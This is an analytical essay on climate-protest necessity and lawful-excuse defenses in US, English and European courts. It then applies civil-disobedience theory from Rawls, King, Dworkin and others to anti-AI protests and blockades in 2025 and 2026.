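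The prosecution had argued that Ward only wanted to advertise a political cause. The judges agreed that a defendant may not offer evidence solely to encourage jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty. That rule would exclude Ward's evidence if his protest had been purely symbolic. If he had been protesting against global warming as a whole, his effect on it would have been "so infinitesimal" that the judges would have had to call the act symbolic. But they treated the shutdown as direct action because he had also named narrower harms, including the particular danger of tar sands oil and the effects of rising seas on Washington, and had physically stopped some of that oil.

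This distinction depends heavily on how a defense lawyer describes the harm, since the effect on the atmosphere is the same under either description. It still distinguishes between stopping some oil and waving banners outside an oil company. It also gives Ward an answer to *Schoon*, the federal ruling against indirect protest, because the oil stopped without anyone in government having to change their mind. The decision won Ward a new trial, and the state's supreme court declined to review it. According to a statement reported in the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Ward*, this made Washington the first state to affirm a climate activist's right to offer the defense.

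The next case was about whether the protester had lawful alternatives. George Taylor, a minister in Spokane, Washington, was worried about climate change and about oil trains derailing in his city. He had written to members of Congress, delivered petitions, lobbied the city council and worked on a ballot initiative to regulate the trains. On September 29, 2016, he joined a protest on railway tracks and refused to leave, and prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train. The first judge heard from a climate scientist, an expert on civil disobedience and an analyst of rail accidents, and allowed the necessity defense. A second judge reversed that ruling, and an appeals court agreed with the reversal, saying that there are "always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws."

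The Washington Supreme Court, in *State of Washington, ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), called this position untenable. Its example was a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. The trespass law is constitutional, and the hiker could have lobbied earlier for a snowstorm exception, but nobody thinks either fact defeats the necessity defense. The justices held that a lawful alternative must be effective to count as reasonable. A defendant can put the issue before a jury with evidence that they tried the alternative, that they had no time to try it, or that there was a history of futile attempts, and Taylor had evidence of such a history.

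This is the most important ruling for the defense's supporters, because it rejects the idea, found in *Schoon*, that petitioning lawmakers is always a reasonable alternative. But the justices applied a stricter test to lawful options than to the illegal protest. Lawful options had to be effective, whereas Taylor had to show only that he was trying to reduce harm and reasonably believed the protest was necessary, not that it had reduced any harm. The ruling would still allow a jury to convict him if it concluded that 45 minutes on the tracks did no more good than the petitions had.

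Another objection, a democratic one, is that people who have campaigned for decades without success have sometimes just failed to persuade enough of their fellow citizens, and it would be odd if losing the argument gave them a right that the winners lack. Ward replied that the contest had been unfair. His proposed witnesses included the political scientist Martin Gilens, and the defense planned to argue that the fossil fuel industry's influence over political institutions had made the ordinary routes unreasonable. This is a factual claim that witnesses can support and prosecutors can attack, but almost any defeated movement could make it, so much would depend on how carefully jurors examined it.

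### Minnesota

Two of Ward's fellow activists, Annette Klapstein and Emily Johnston, helped shut down a pipeline in Minnesota on the same day. Prosecutors charged them along with one man who had filmed the action and another who had telephoned the pipeline company. In October 2017 the trial judge let them present a necessity defense, which MPR News called an "unusual step" in *Minnesota judge allows necessity defense in pipeline case* (2017). The decision was more surprising than those in Washington because Minnesota's test is stricter. A defendant there must show that the harm was imminent and that breaking the law had a direct causal connection to preventing it.

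The prosecutors appealed, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *State of Minnesota vs. Annette Marie Klapstein* (2018), dismissed the appeal because they hadn't shown that the order would have a critical impact on their case. The judges said in a footnote that they were not deciding whether necessity applied. The state's supreme court then declined to hear the matter. *Minn. Supreme Court allows pipeline protesters to use climate 'necessity defense'* (MPR News, 2018) reported the protesters' victory, but neither court had approved the defense.

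Judge Francis Connolly's dissent is a good statement of the objections the defendants faced. On alternatives, he wrote that they had chosen crime as "their idea of a more effective resort" when legislatures, regulators and courts were all open to them. On causation, he noted that in their own brief the defendants described only an anticipated causal connection, through raising awareness. His treatment of imminence is weaker. He reasoned that the pipeline was legal and that courts don't recognize harm from a practice the law specifically condones, so no harm could be imminent. He didn't answer the defendants' argument about timing, because he didn't discuss how soon climate change would do harm or when it would be too late to prevent it.

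The necessity defense never reached the jury either. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Klapstein*, the trial judge dismissed the charges against the three remaining defendants in October 2018, on the second day of trial, because the prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that anyone had damaged the pipeline. The defendants had not yet begun their case.

### Judges who found the protest justified

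A few judges have gone further and ruled that a climate protest was necessary. In 2018 a Massachusetts judge cleared 13 people who had physically blocked the construction of a gas pipeline through a Boston neighborhood. Prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions before the hearing, and the judge found the protesters not responsible on the basis of necessity. The Sightline Institute, a Seattle environmental policy research group, slightly overstated the verdict by describing it as not guilty. The ruling stood, but a trial judge's decision binds no other court, and very little was at stake once the charges were no longer criminal.

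In November 2018, about a dozen activists dressed as tennis players staged a match inside a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne. They wanted Roger Federer, whom the bank sponsored, to drop the sponsorship because the bank invested in fossil fuels. A local judge acquitted them of trespass in January 2020, reasoning that the danger from climate change was imminent and that the stunt was the only effective way to get the bank to respond. A cantonal appeals court convicted them that September. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected the necessity argument in 2021 because it did not see the immediate danger that the criminal code requires.

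The appeals courts had the stronger argument. Even on a generous view of imminence, the tennis match could reduce emissions only if it embarrassed Federer, he then pressed the bank, and the bank's decision led someone to burn less fossil fuel. The judge's claim that nothing lawful would have worked is also hard to believe, because the campaign was aimed at a celebrity's reputation.

In the third case, an activist in Flensburg, northern Germany, occupied a tree in a small wood that developers wanted to clear for a hotel. A local judge acquitted the activist of trespass in 2022. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and the judge treated climate protection as an interest that the necessity defense can cover. The state's higher regional court overturned the acquittal in August 2023 and sent the case back.

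The Flensburg protest was much more closely connected to its aim, because nobody can safely fell a tree while someone is sitting in it. But a tree or two makes no measurable difference to the climate, and a planning process had already dealt with the woodland. More direct climate protests directly prevent smaller harms.

### Lawful excuse and the English juries

English climate defendants had their best results with a different defense. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it an offense to damage someone else's property "without lawful excuse". One kind of lawful excuse covers people who act to protect property they believe is in immediate need of protection, by means they believe are reasonable. These beliefs must be honest but don't have to be justified, and once the defense is raised, the prosecution has to disprove it.

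In October 2007, Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent and painted the prime minister's first name on it. Removing the paint cost about £30,000. Six people stood trial in 2008 and said they had acted to protect property around the world from climate change. James Hansen, a prominent NASA climate scientist, testified for them, as he would later offer to do for Ward. The jury acquitted all six under the statute on lawful excuse, which is much easier for a defendant to satisfy than necessity, though people often describe Kingsnorth as a necessity case.

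Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't know from the verdict whether they accepted the whole argument, thought the prosecution had failed to disprove an honest belief, or just liked the defendants. It is equally unclear why a London jury acquitted the "Shell Six" in 2021 of damaging the oil company's headquarters. The judge had refused them a full necessity defense and had directed the jury that most of them had no defense in law. But English judges can't order a jury to convict, so an acquittal stands even if the jurors disregarded such a direction.

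Defendants then turned to another part of the Act, which excuses a person who believes that the owner would have consented to the damage if they had known about it "and its circumstances". In July and August 2020 a group called Beyond Politics threw pink paint at the offices of several charities and political parties, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Green Party. Repairs at Christian Aid alone cost £9,458. The trial judge found no evidence to support the group's other defenses, including necessity, but let the jury consider consent. One defendant, whom the courts call C, testified that if the people in charge had been emotionally engaged with the climate emergency, they would have consented to "a bit of pink paint being thrown". The jury acquitted her.

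The Attorney General's Office said the argument had led to acquittals over the previous year and asked the appeal judges to clarify the law. A ruling in such a case cannot overturn an acquittal, so C's would stand.

The Court of Appeal, in *Attorney General's Reference On A Point Of Law No. 1 Of 2023* (2024), accepted that the test depends on what the defendant honestly believed. But it held that the word "its" limits the relevant circumstances to those of the damage itself, such as its time, place and extent. Jurors may consider that the damage was part of a protest against climate change, because that is a fact about the damage, but not the merits, urgency or importance of the cause. Evidence about the effects of climate change is inadmissible for this defense. The defendant must also have been sure that the owner would have consented at the time of the damage. Hoping to persuade the owner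 afterwards is not enough.

This is a reasonable reading of the statute. C's evidence that the paint had to be a shock so that people would "wake up" suggests that she expected to persuade the owners later. The headline of DeSmog's *Court of Appeal Rules Climate Crisis a Matter of 'Opinion'* (2024) was wrong, because the judges expressed no doubt about climate science and held only that it was irrelevant to this defense. But their main illustration somewhat undermines their reasoning. They imagined a stranger who breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day, and they counted the need for speed and the importance of the rescue among the circumstances of the damage, although these are the urgency and importance of the stranger's cause. The real difference between the two cases is that breaking the window frees the child, whereas the paint doesn't reduce warming, so the English judges' distinction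 also depends on causation.

DeSmog argued more convincingly that the run of acquittals showed how seriously jurors take climate evidence when they are allowed to hear it, and that the ruling would keep such evidence from them in future. In *Climate protests and juries*, the barrister Dharsha Jegatheeswaran (2024) concluded that the ruling had limited the consent defense but had not removed it. The Court of Appeal also told judges to use considerable caution before withdrawing any defense, and to do so only if no reasonable jury could accept it.

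The defence that the Kingsnorth defendants used had narrowed too. In 2021 the High Court considered the case of a protester who had spray-painted council offices in Cambridgeshire to make the council act on climate change. It held that damage meant to put pressure on a public authority does not protect property in the way the Act requires.

### England and Europe in 2025 and 2026

Blánaid Ní Chearnaigh (2026) writes in *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam* that English judges have been closing off the defenses climate protesters can use at trial, while insisting that a protester's conscience matters at sentencing.

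The sentencing half of the argument comes from the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others* (2025), an appeal by 16 people who had taken part in Just Stop Oil protests. The court held that a sincere motive is relevant to how blameworthy a protester is, though it counts for less as the protest becomes more disproportionate. It shortened the sentences of five people who had planned to disrupt the M25, London's orbital motorway, because the trial judge had ignored their motives. Roger Hallam's sentence was cut from five years to four, which is still very long for helping to organize a protest.

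At trial, results depended heavily on the judge. In February 2025 Diana Warner, a retired doctor, stood trial in Leeds for stopping a train carrying wood to the Drax power station. The delay lasted less than a minute. The Canary's *Drax protester get preposterous sentence for blocking a train for ONE MINUTE* (2025) reports that the jurors sent the judge a note saying they were finding it difficult, as a matter of conscience, to reach a verdict. The judge replied that they had sworn to try the case "on the evidence not your conscience". They convicted her. She received a conditional discharge, which means no punishment unless she offends again, and had to pay £4,380 in costs. The note is unusually direct evidence that a jury can hesitate to convict even when it does not doubt the facts.

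Other defendants did better that year. Mel Carrington, a spokesperson for Just Stop Oil, was acquitted in June after blocking departure gates at Gatwick Airport with suitcases, as Index on Censorship reported in *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025). The Canary quoted a defendant who, after a jury acquittal in a 2025 Just Stop Oil case, thanked the prosecutors for agreeing a set of facts about the climate and the judge for letting jurors decide whether the protesters had a reasonable excuse. In November, a London jury convicted six people of public nuisance after the judge kept both the climate facts and the "reasonable excuse" defense from the jurors. Haroon Siddique (2025) reported that other activists from the same demonstration had been allowed both and had been acquitted. It is hard to defend a system in which people who joined the same protest are allowed different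 defenses.

The appeal judges have mostly sided with the stricter trial judges. In June 2026 they upheld the convictions of five Just Stop Oil members over an attempt to get through the fence at Heathrow Airport. According to Solicitors Journal's *Rosa Hicks and others* (2026), the jury had heard agreed facts about the climate emergency, but the trial judge had told jurors that their own opinions on climate change were irrelevant to the verdict. The Court of Appeal found this entirely appropriate, so jurors may hear evidence about climate change without being allowed to act on it.

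Judges stop some defendants from making such arguments. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that a judge ruled out arguments about consent and proportionality before the September 2026 trial of two supporters who had sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic building in Oxford. He also indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that they might otherwise go to prison. They received suspended sentences.

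The most recent acquittal came on November 25, 2026, when a jury cleared five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to damage the London headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. The group called the verdict a victory for common sense, but it may have had little to do with the climate. One defendant, Alison Fleming, said the prosecution had no evidence of a conspiracy, and jurors who agreed with her would have had to acquit whatever they thought about global warming.

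A conscientious motive could even begin to count against a defendant. Ní Chearnaigh describes how a judge in June 2026 sentenced four pro-Palestinian activists for damaging an arms company's factory and found that the offense had a "terrorist connection", although nobody had charged them with terrorism. The legal definition of terrorism includes a political or ideological purpose, so the kind of motive that shortened the M25 sentences can lengthen others. No court has applied this to climate protest, but Ní Chearnaigh thinks serious damage by climate activists could meet the definition.

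The question is still open elsewhere in Europe. In October 2026, a Spanish court acquitted 11 Greenpeace activists over a protest at a gas port. Lindsay Bigda's *Justice for Sagunto 11* presents the acquittal as a victory for the right to protest rather than for necessity. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (2026) intervened in an appeal about protest and the limits of the necessity defense. It addressed, among other issues, whether necessity is a justification or an excuse.

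### Counting the results

Campaigners and journalists often report three different things as a win for the climate necessity defense. A judge may let defendants present the defense, a jury may acquit them without giving reasons, or a court may rule that their actions were justified. The table sorts the eleven successes discussed here by outcome, leaving out the Gatwick and Spanish acquittals.

| Case | What the defendants obtained | What happened next |
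| --- | --- | --- |
| Klapstein, Minnesota, 2017 | Permission | Judge dismissed the charges for lack of evidence of damage |
| Ward, Washington, 2019 | Permission | Appeals court ordered a new trial |
| Taylor (*Haskell*), Washington, 2021 | Permission | Case went back to the lower court |
| Kingsnorth Six, England, 2008 | Jury acquittal | Final |
| Shell Six, England, 2021 | Jury acquittal | Final |
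| Beyond Politics, England, 2023 | Jury acquittal | Final, but appeal judges restricted the defense in 2024 |
| Just Stop Oil, England, 2025 | Jury acquittal | Final |
| Extinction Rebellion, England, 2026 | Jury acquittal | Final |
| Boston pipeline, Massachusetts, 2018 | Ruling that the act was justified | Stood, but sets no precedent |
| Lausanne bank, Switzerland, 2020 | Ruling that the act was justified | Reversed |
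| Flensburg tree, Germany, 2022 | Ruling that the act was justified | Reversed |

These cases include three permissions to argue necessity, five jury acquittals and three rulings of justification. Only the Boston ruling survived. The cases are well known, and most protesters who lose attract little attention, so they don't show how often protesters win. But they do show how little support there is for the claim that courts have accepted climate necessity. There is much better support, at least in Washington, for the claim that some courts will let a jury consider it.

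### What made some judges receptive

The wording of Washington's law helped the defendants there a great deal. The state's necessity defense does not separately require imminence, and the act need only be aimed at avoiding "or minimizing" a harm. In principle, someone trying to reduce a vast danger slightly can meet that test. The same person would struggle in Minnesota, which requires an imminent harm and a direct causal link, or in California, which requires an emergency.

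The Washington judges were also ruling on whether to hear evidence, which is easier to grant than an acquittal. They had to take the defendants' evidence as true, and they thought excluding it threatened a constitutional right. The judges in Lausanne and Flensburg had to find that the protesters were right to break the law, and higher courts soon disagreed.

The defendants in Washington had also prepared unusually well. Ward could point to 40 years of work and Taylor to a long list of petitions and meetings, so neither seemed to have turned to crime first. Both brought experts on a danger that scientists broadly agree about, whereas a defendant who feared an AI catastrophe would find experts on both sides. Both also tied the global problem to a local one. The oil trains Taylor protested ran through the middle of Spokane, and a derailment there is the kind of sudden accident the necessity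 defense has long covered.

Finally, the justices in Taylor's case stressed how little harm he had done. He had told the railway in advance, damaged nothing and held up the yard for 45 minutes, at a time when no trains were due. A jury weighing harms would find that he caused almost none, which helps his defense. But if no trains were due, he can't have stopped any oil from passing through Spokane that day, and a prosecutor could point this out at his trial.

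## The case for open, non-violent lawbreaking

A jury could convict George Taylor even if he was right to stand on the tracks. Writers on civil disobedience start from that possibility. They generally expect courts to convict protesters, and they try to explain when someone who accepts most of a democracy's laws may break one anyway.

### The duty to obey

Many people think they have a moral duty to obey the law, including laws they dislike. One argument is that people who disagree about almost everything still need common rules, and a democracy gives each of them a say in making them. Someone who obeys only the laws they agree with benefits when others obey laws they dislike, but doesn't do the same in return.

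Few philosophers think the duty to obey the law always outweighs other considerations. In *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law* (1985), the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt concluded that the duty exists but doesn't cover every application of a just law, even under a just government. He also concluded that it doesn't always outweigh the good that disobedience can do. For example, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road to get a bleeding passenger to hospital is clearly justified.

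AI protesters need an exception like this because most of the laws they break are good ones. In a passage quoted in the Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members' Day* notes, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin says that people may disobey "whenever the law wrongly invades" their rights against the government. That right doesn't help protesters who sit in a company's doorway, because removing them for trespass doesn't normally violate their rights.

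Critics also worry that disobedience spreads. Pineda (2013), in *Political action & the uncivil right to resist*, quotes the majority statement in *To Establish Justice*, an American report from the late 1960s, which compared even non-violent disobedience to a "cancerous growth" on democracy. According to Pineda, the evidence went against the claim that civil disobedience leads to violence.

### Rawls and King

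The best-known account of when civil disobedience is justified is John Rawls's, in sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He wrote only about a "nearly just" society, meaning a working democracy that still commits some serious injustices. Protesters in such a society appeal to the majority's sense of justice by arguing that a law or policy violates principles the majority already accepts. Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech, so he thought it must be open and non-violent, and that it could warn people but not threaten them.

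He set three conditions:

- The protest is against a substantial and clear injustice, preferably a violation of basic liberties or of fair equality of opportunity.
- Ordinary political appeals, made in good faith, have failed. Protesters needn't have tried everything, but the majority must have shown itself "immovable or apathetic".
- So many groups with equally good claims are not disobeying at once that together they would damage respect for the law and the constitution.

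Rawls called these conditions presumptions rather than strict rules. If a legislature banned the religion of a defenseless minority, for example, he wouldn't expect the minority to start by petitioning. He also thought that someone who met all three conditions should still consider whether the protest was wise and whether it might injure innocent people.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) lists four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting the facts, negotiating, "self-purification" and direct action. Self-purification meant workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take a blow without hitting back. In Birmingham, Alabama, merchants had promised to take down humiliating racial signs, but most of the signs stayed up. King's group then planned protests, but delayed them until after the city's mayoral election. King wanted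 the sit-ins and marches to create enough tension to force the city to negotiate after it had refused.

King and Rawls both thought that protesters should accept the penalty. King wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law openly and goes to jail to rouse the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law. Rawls was more interested in proof of sincerity. He noted that it is hard to convince others that one is acting on conscience, "or even to be sure of this before oneself", and accepting punishment helps with both.

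Neither of them thought the protester deserved the punishment. Rawls also let protesters contest the charge in court, so a protester can consistently accept arrest and then plead necessity, as Taylor and Kenneth Ward did. Rawls thought judges should reduce or suspend the sentence when political principles could justify the protest. The English Court of Appeal took a similar but much less generous approach when it cut the M25 planners' sentences.

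The assumption that society is nearly just can be disputed. *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, a review on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests that American injustice may have been less obvious to a white professor in Massachusetts than to poor Black people in the South. It also calls Rawls's kind of civil disobedience "awfully narrow". AI protesters who think that technology companies have bought the government face a milder version of this problem, since appealing to the majority achieves little if the majority doesn't decide what the government does.

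### Protests against AI in 2025 and 2026

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Wynd Kaufmyn was later sentenced to 14 days in jail for the last of these blockades, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

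Hunger strikers, like people who practice civil disobedience, try to show conviction by suffering for it, though a hunger strike breaks no law. In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Elliot Callender began a strike outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wants the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender would end the strike if any one of eight conditions were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside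 Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

Other protests had little to do with extinction. On August 10, 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organized the protest. Raya Gupta, a student organizer, talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech".

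In *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, Wilkins (2026) counted at least 37 arrests at data center protests in the United States that year, as of early August. The people arrested were angry with their elected officials, and Wilkins writes that all of them felt the officials were deferring to technology companies instead of their constituents. But an arrest isn't always evidence of civil disobedience. Pablo Payan, for example, doesn't seem to have set out to break any law. He refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a planned Amazon data center. Officers escorted him out and then arrested him for trespass and disorderly conduct. He says they arrested him after he asked why they were removing him.

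In early November, about a dozen people entered the lobby of Anthropic's New York office to protest against "billionaires" and the company's upcoming share sale (Pak, 2026, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*). The sale on November 19 drew protests on both coasts. At the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York, police arrested at least four people who rushed to block the front door. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that these protesters objected to the risk to ordinary people's pensions and to the use of AI in surveillance and war.

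The San Francisco blockade that day was mainly about losing control of AI. Dozens of people sat or stood in Anthropic's doorway from around noon, and private security guards couldn't persuade them to leave. One protester, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, called the building "a crime scene", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). At about 2:30 p.m., police arrested four people. Pho reported that Reichstadter was among them and that police planned to give each a ticket and a court date.

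### Last resorts, penalties and crowds

Stop AI's early blockades don't fit Rawls's second condition well. The group was blocking doors within months of its founding, and it had suffered nothing like the Birmingham merchants' broken promise. Its members could reply that other people had been warning about AI for years, and Rawls does count apathy as a failed appeal. But apathy requires having heard the argument, and most voters in 2024 probably had not.

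The case was stronger by November 2026, after two years of protests and public warnings from researchers. Even then, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, told The San Francisco Focal that "the next step is for governments to step in". If he is right, people can still campaign lawfully for government intervention. Rawls would answer that people can always campaign lawfully, and that what matters is whether more campaigning is likely to be fruitless.

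The protesters did better on accepting the penalty. Gazetteer SF reported before Kaufmyn's trial that she was prepared to serve time if it helped spread the group's warnings. Reichstadter is a harder case, because police arrested him again outside OpenAI for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. King was jailed in Birmingham for a similar act, marching in defiance of a court injunction. The US Supreme Court later upheld the convictions, and Pineda quotes its remark that respect for the judicial process "is a small price to pay" for the civilizing effect of law. Openly breaking a court order is therefore compatible with King's example, though it challenges the legal system more directly than trespass does.

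San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury in Kaufmyn's case had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". If the protesters did endanger the public, Rawls would take that seriously, because he thought protesters must consider injury to bystanders.

In 1971, Rawls thought his third condition would rarely apply, but it describes November 19 quite well. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine groups at the Nasdaq, including climate campaigners, socialists and the AIDS activist group Act Up. A few arrests in two cities don't threaten the constitution, but Rawls also worried that the public can absorb only so many appeals before it starts to misunderstand them. Someone who saw the news that day could easily have concluded that the protesters in San Francisco were also worried about pension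 funds.

### Dworkin on persuasion and coercion

Dworkin's essay "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" is the best guide to what kind of protest an AI blockade is. He presented it in Bonn in 1983, at a Social Democratic Party conference, when many Germans were protesting the arrival of new American nuclear missiles. Dworkin wanted a "working theory" that people could accept whether or not they agreed with the protesters, so he proposed judging disobedience by the type of conviction behind it rather than by whether that conviction was correct.

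Dworkin distinguished three types of civil disobedience. Disobedience based on integrity happens when the law orders people to do something their conscience forbids, as when American law required Northerners to hand over people who had escaped from slavery. Disobedience based on justice opposes a majority that is violating other people's rights, as the civil rights sit-ins did. Disobedience based on policy opposes a decision the protesters think is unwise or dangerous for everyone, including the majority. Dworkin put the missile protests in this last category.

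Each type has its own requirements. A Northerner asked to hand over a fugitive slave can refuse at once, because handing the person over can't be undone. People who object to an injustice should try ordinary politics before breaking the law, and should not break it if doing so is likely to make the injustice worse.

The protesters' strategy matters too. Those using a persuasive strategy break the law to make the majority listen, and hope that it will change its mind. Those using a coercive strategy, which Dworkin called "non-persuasive", try to make a policy so expensive or inconvenient that the majority gives it up without being convinced.

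Dworkin thought that civil disobedience was hardest to defend when it used coercion to oppose a policy. Majority rule is a fair way to settle what is good for everyone, because everyone has a stake and people disagree. A recognized exception is that a majority may not trample on the rights of a minority, and people who protest against injustice can appeal to it even when they use pressure. People who protest against a policy can't, since they claim only that the majority has misjudged the common interest. Persuading the majority leaves the decision with it, but coercing it replaces its judgment with a minority's. The minority's opponents could do the same. For example, someone who thinks that AI will soon cure a child's disease could blockade the offices of a group that wants to pause AI.

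Dworkin doubted that the missile protests were persuasive. The argument about deterrence was complicated and the public had already heard much of it, so he didn't see what a trespass could add. He also thought the protests came close to blackmail. The philosopher Richard Norman, in a reply also titled *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, welcomed the search for a working theory but rejected this conclusion.

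A good reason to side with Norman is that protesters at a missile base could not have believed that sitting in the road would make the missiles too expensive. Pressure that weak can succeed only by drawing attention and showing that the protesters are sincere, and both are forms of persuasion. Blocking a door for two and a half hours was even less likely to coerce a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation.

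Some of the protesters talk as if they could force the company to stop. Thomas Sorgen said of recursive self-improvement that "we have to stop it". In a statement quoted by KQED, Stop AI claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, but the group also said that its blockades had "gotten attention around the world". The claim about attention is much easier to defend. The table below classifies the main protests in Dworkin's terms.

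| Protest | Main complaint | Type of conviction | Likely way of working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger strikes outside AI companies | Companies are risking everyone's lives | Policy, or justice if imposing the risk wrongs people | Persuasion, plus concern for the striker's health |
| OpenAI's Washington office | Jobs, water and bought elections | Mostly justice | Persuasion |
| Data center protests | Officials ignore residents | Justice and local policy | Persuasion |
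| Nasdaq | Pensions, surveillance and war | Mostly justice | Persuasion |
| Anthropic's San Francisco office | Loss of control over AI | Policy, or justice if imposing the risk wrongs people | Persuasion, though some protesters spoke of stopping the work |

None of these protests is based on integrity, because no law orders the protesters to build AI. Oddly, on Dworkin's scheme, fear of human extinction looks like a worse basis for disobedience than a complaint about pensions. Extinction would kill the majority too, so it seems to be a policy mistake rather than an injustice.

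Dworkin's argument was about overriding a majority, though, and no electorate voted for Anthropic to train its models. Coercing a company is therefore somewhat easier to justify than coercing a public that has made a decision, but still not easy, because the public could have banned the work and hasn't.

### A disputed forecast or an injustice

Rawls gives critics of AI protest a strong argument. He thought that civil disobedience was usually a bad way to contest economic policy, because judging such policies takes "theoretical and speculative beliefs", a lot of statistics and some "plain hunch". The public can't see that a training run might end in catastrophe as plainly as it can see that a law denies people the vote, and experts disagree enormously about the risk. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) mentions an OpenAI employee who put the risk of extinction at 70% without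 serious regulation and a coordinated slowdown, but plenty of other people think the risk is negligible.

The best reply is that exposing people to a serious risk without their consent can wrong them even if nothing happens. Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun will probably not fire, and the stranger may never find out, but almost everyone would say that the shooter wronged them. On this view, protesters need to show only that the chance of an AI catastrophe is too large for a company to impose on everyone else, even if a catastrophe is unlikely. If it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million expected deaths.

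The companies have helped make this argument. Anthropic, for example, warned of catastrophic risk before the share sale. Trazzi, who helped organize a march on three AI companies in March 2026, told reporters that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Holdo quotes, found it farcical that a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for a non-violent protest while the executives were not.

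This reply is partly right. Every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and we don't call that an injustice. But drivers follow public rules about how much risk is acceptable, and most pedestrians benefit from roads and run similar risks themselves. The owners of an AI company would receive far more of the profits than a farmer in Kenya, who would die in the same catastrophe and can't vote in American elections. Children and future generations are in a similar position. These are recognizable complaints about justice, and they don't depend on a precise forecast.

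The protesters' arguments depend on at least a rough estimate of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, developing AI is more like driving than like playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. The companies can also argue that stopping would harm people, such as patients who would have lived with better medicine, or everyone, if a more reckless competitor builds the technology first. If every option puts somebody at risk without their consent, the lack of consent is not a reason to choose one option over another. It is a much better argument for letting the public decide than for the outcome the protesters prefer.

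Some critics of Rawls would avoid the problem by dropping his requirement that disobedience target injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that values such as security and transparency might also be legitimate grounds for disobedience. Protection from catastrophe is clearly a matter of security, but accepting security as a ground would also admit many ordinary policy disputes, including nearly any in which someone feels unsafe.

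### Rights, conviction and democratic failure

In "Democratic Disobedience" (2005), the law professor Daniel Markovits offered a theory better suited to these cases. He thought theories like those of Rawls and Dworkin explained protests against oppression fairly well, but not protests over subjects like nuclear weapons or globalization. Even in healthy democracies, an issue can stay off the agenda because parties avoid it, interest groups suppress it, or nobody reopens an old decision. Markovits argued that disobedience can be justified when it makes the public reconsider such an issue. He allowed some coercion, but only enough to get the issue considered, not to dictate the result. He also thought protesters should stop once the public has properly engaged with the question.

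Markovits's argument supports the early AI blockades better than Rawls's does, because companies were making decisions that might affect everyone and legislatures had barely discussed them. The argument also supports the data center protests, if residents are right that officials weren't listening. But it weakens as protests succeed in drawing public attention to AI. By August 2026 Wilkins was calling AI an "omni-cause" for Americans across the political spectrum. Stop AI could fairly respond that anger about water and jobs is different from having considered the risk of extinction. But if voters consider that risk and choose to continue AI development, Markovits's justification no longer applies.

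The argument also favors demands that help the public judge for itself. According to TechSpot, Callender wants a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would do this. The argument gives less support to a demand that Anthropic spend 80% of its revenue on lobbying for a treaty, because that would settle the question before the public had judged it.

The philosopher David Lefkowitz argued in "On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience" (2007) that protesters can have a right to disobey even when they are wrong about the issue. He held that citizens of a legitimate democracy have a duty either to obey the law or to disobey it in a public, suitably restrained way. A minority may lose a vote because it ran out of time or money rather than because its arguments were bad, and open disobedience gives it another chance to persuade people. Lefkowitz thought that the state may penalize such protesters,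 partly to discourage overuse, but may not punish them in the sense of condemning what they did. A judge who accepted this could still have fined Kaufmyn, but the district attorney's "resounding message" would have been inappropriate.

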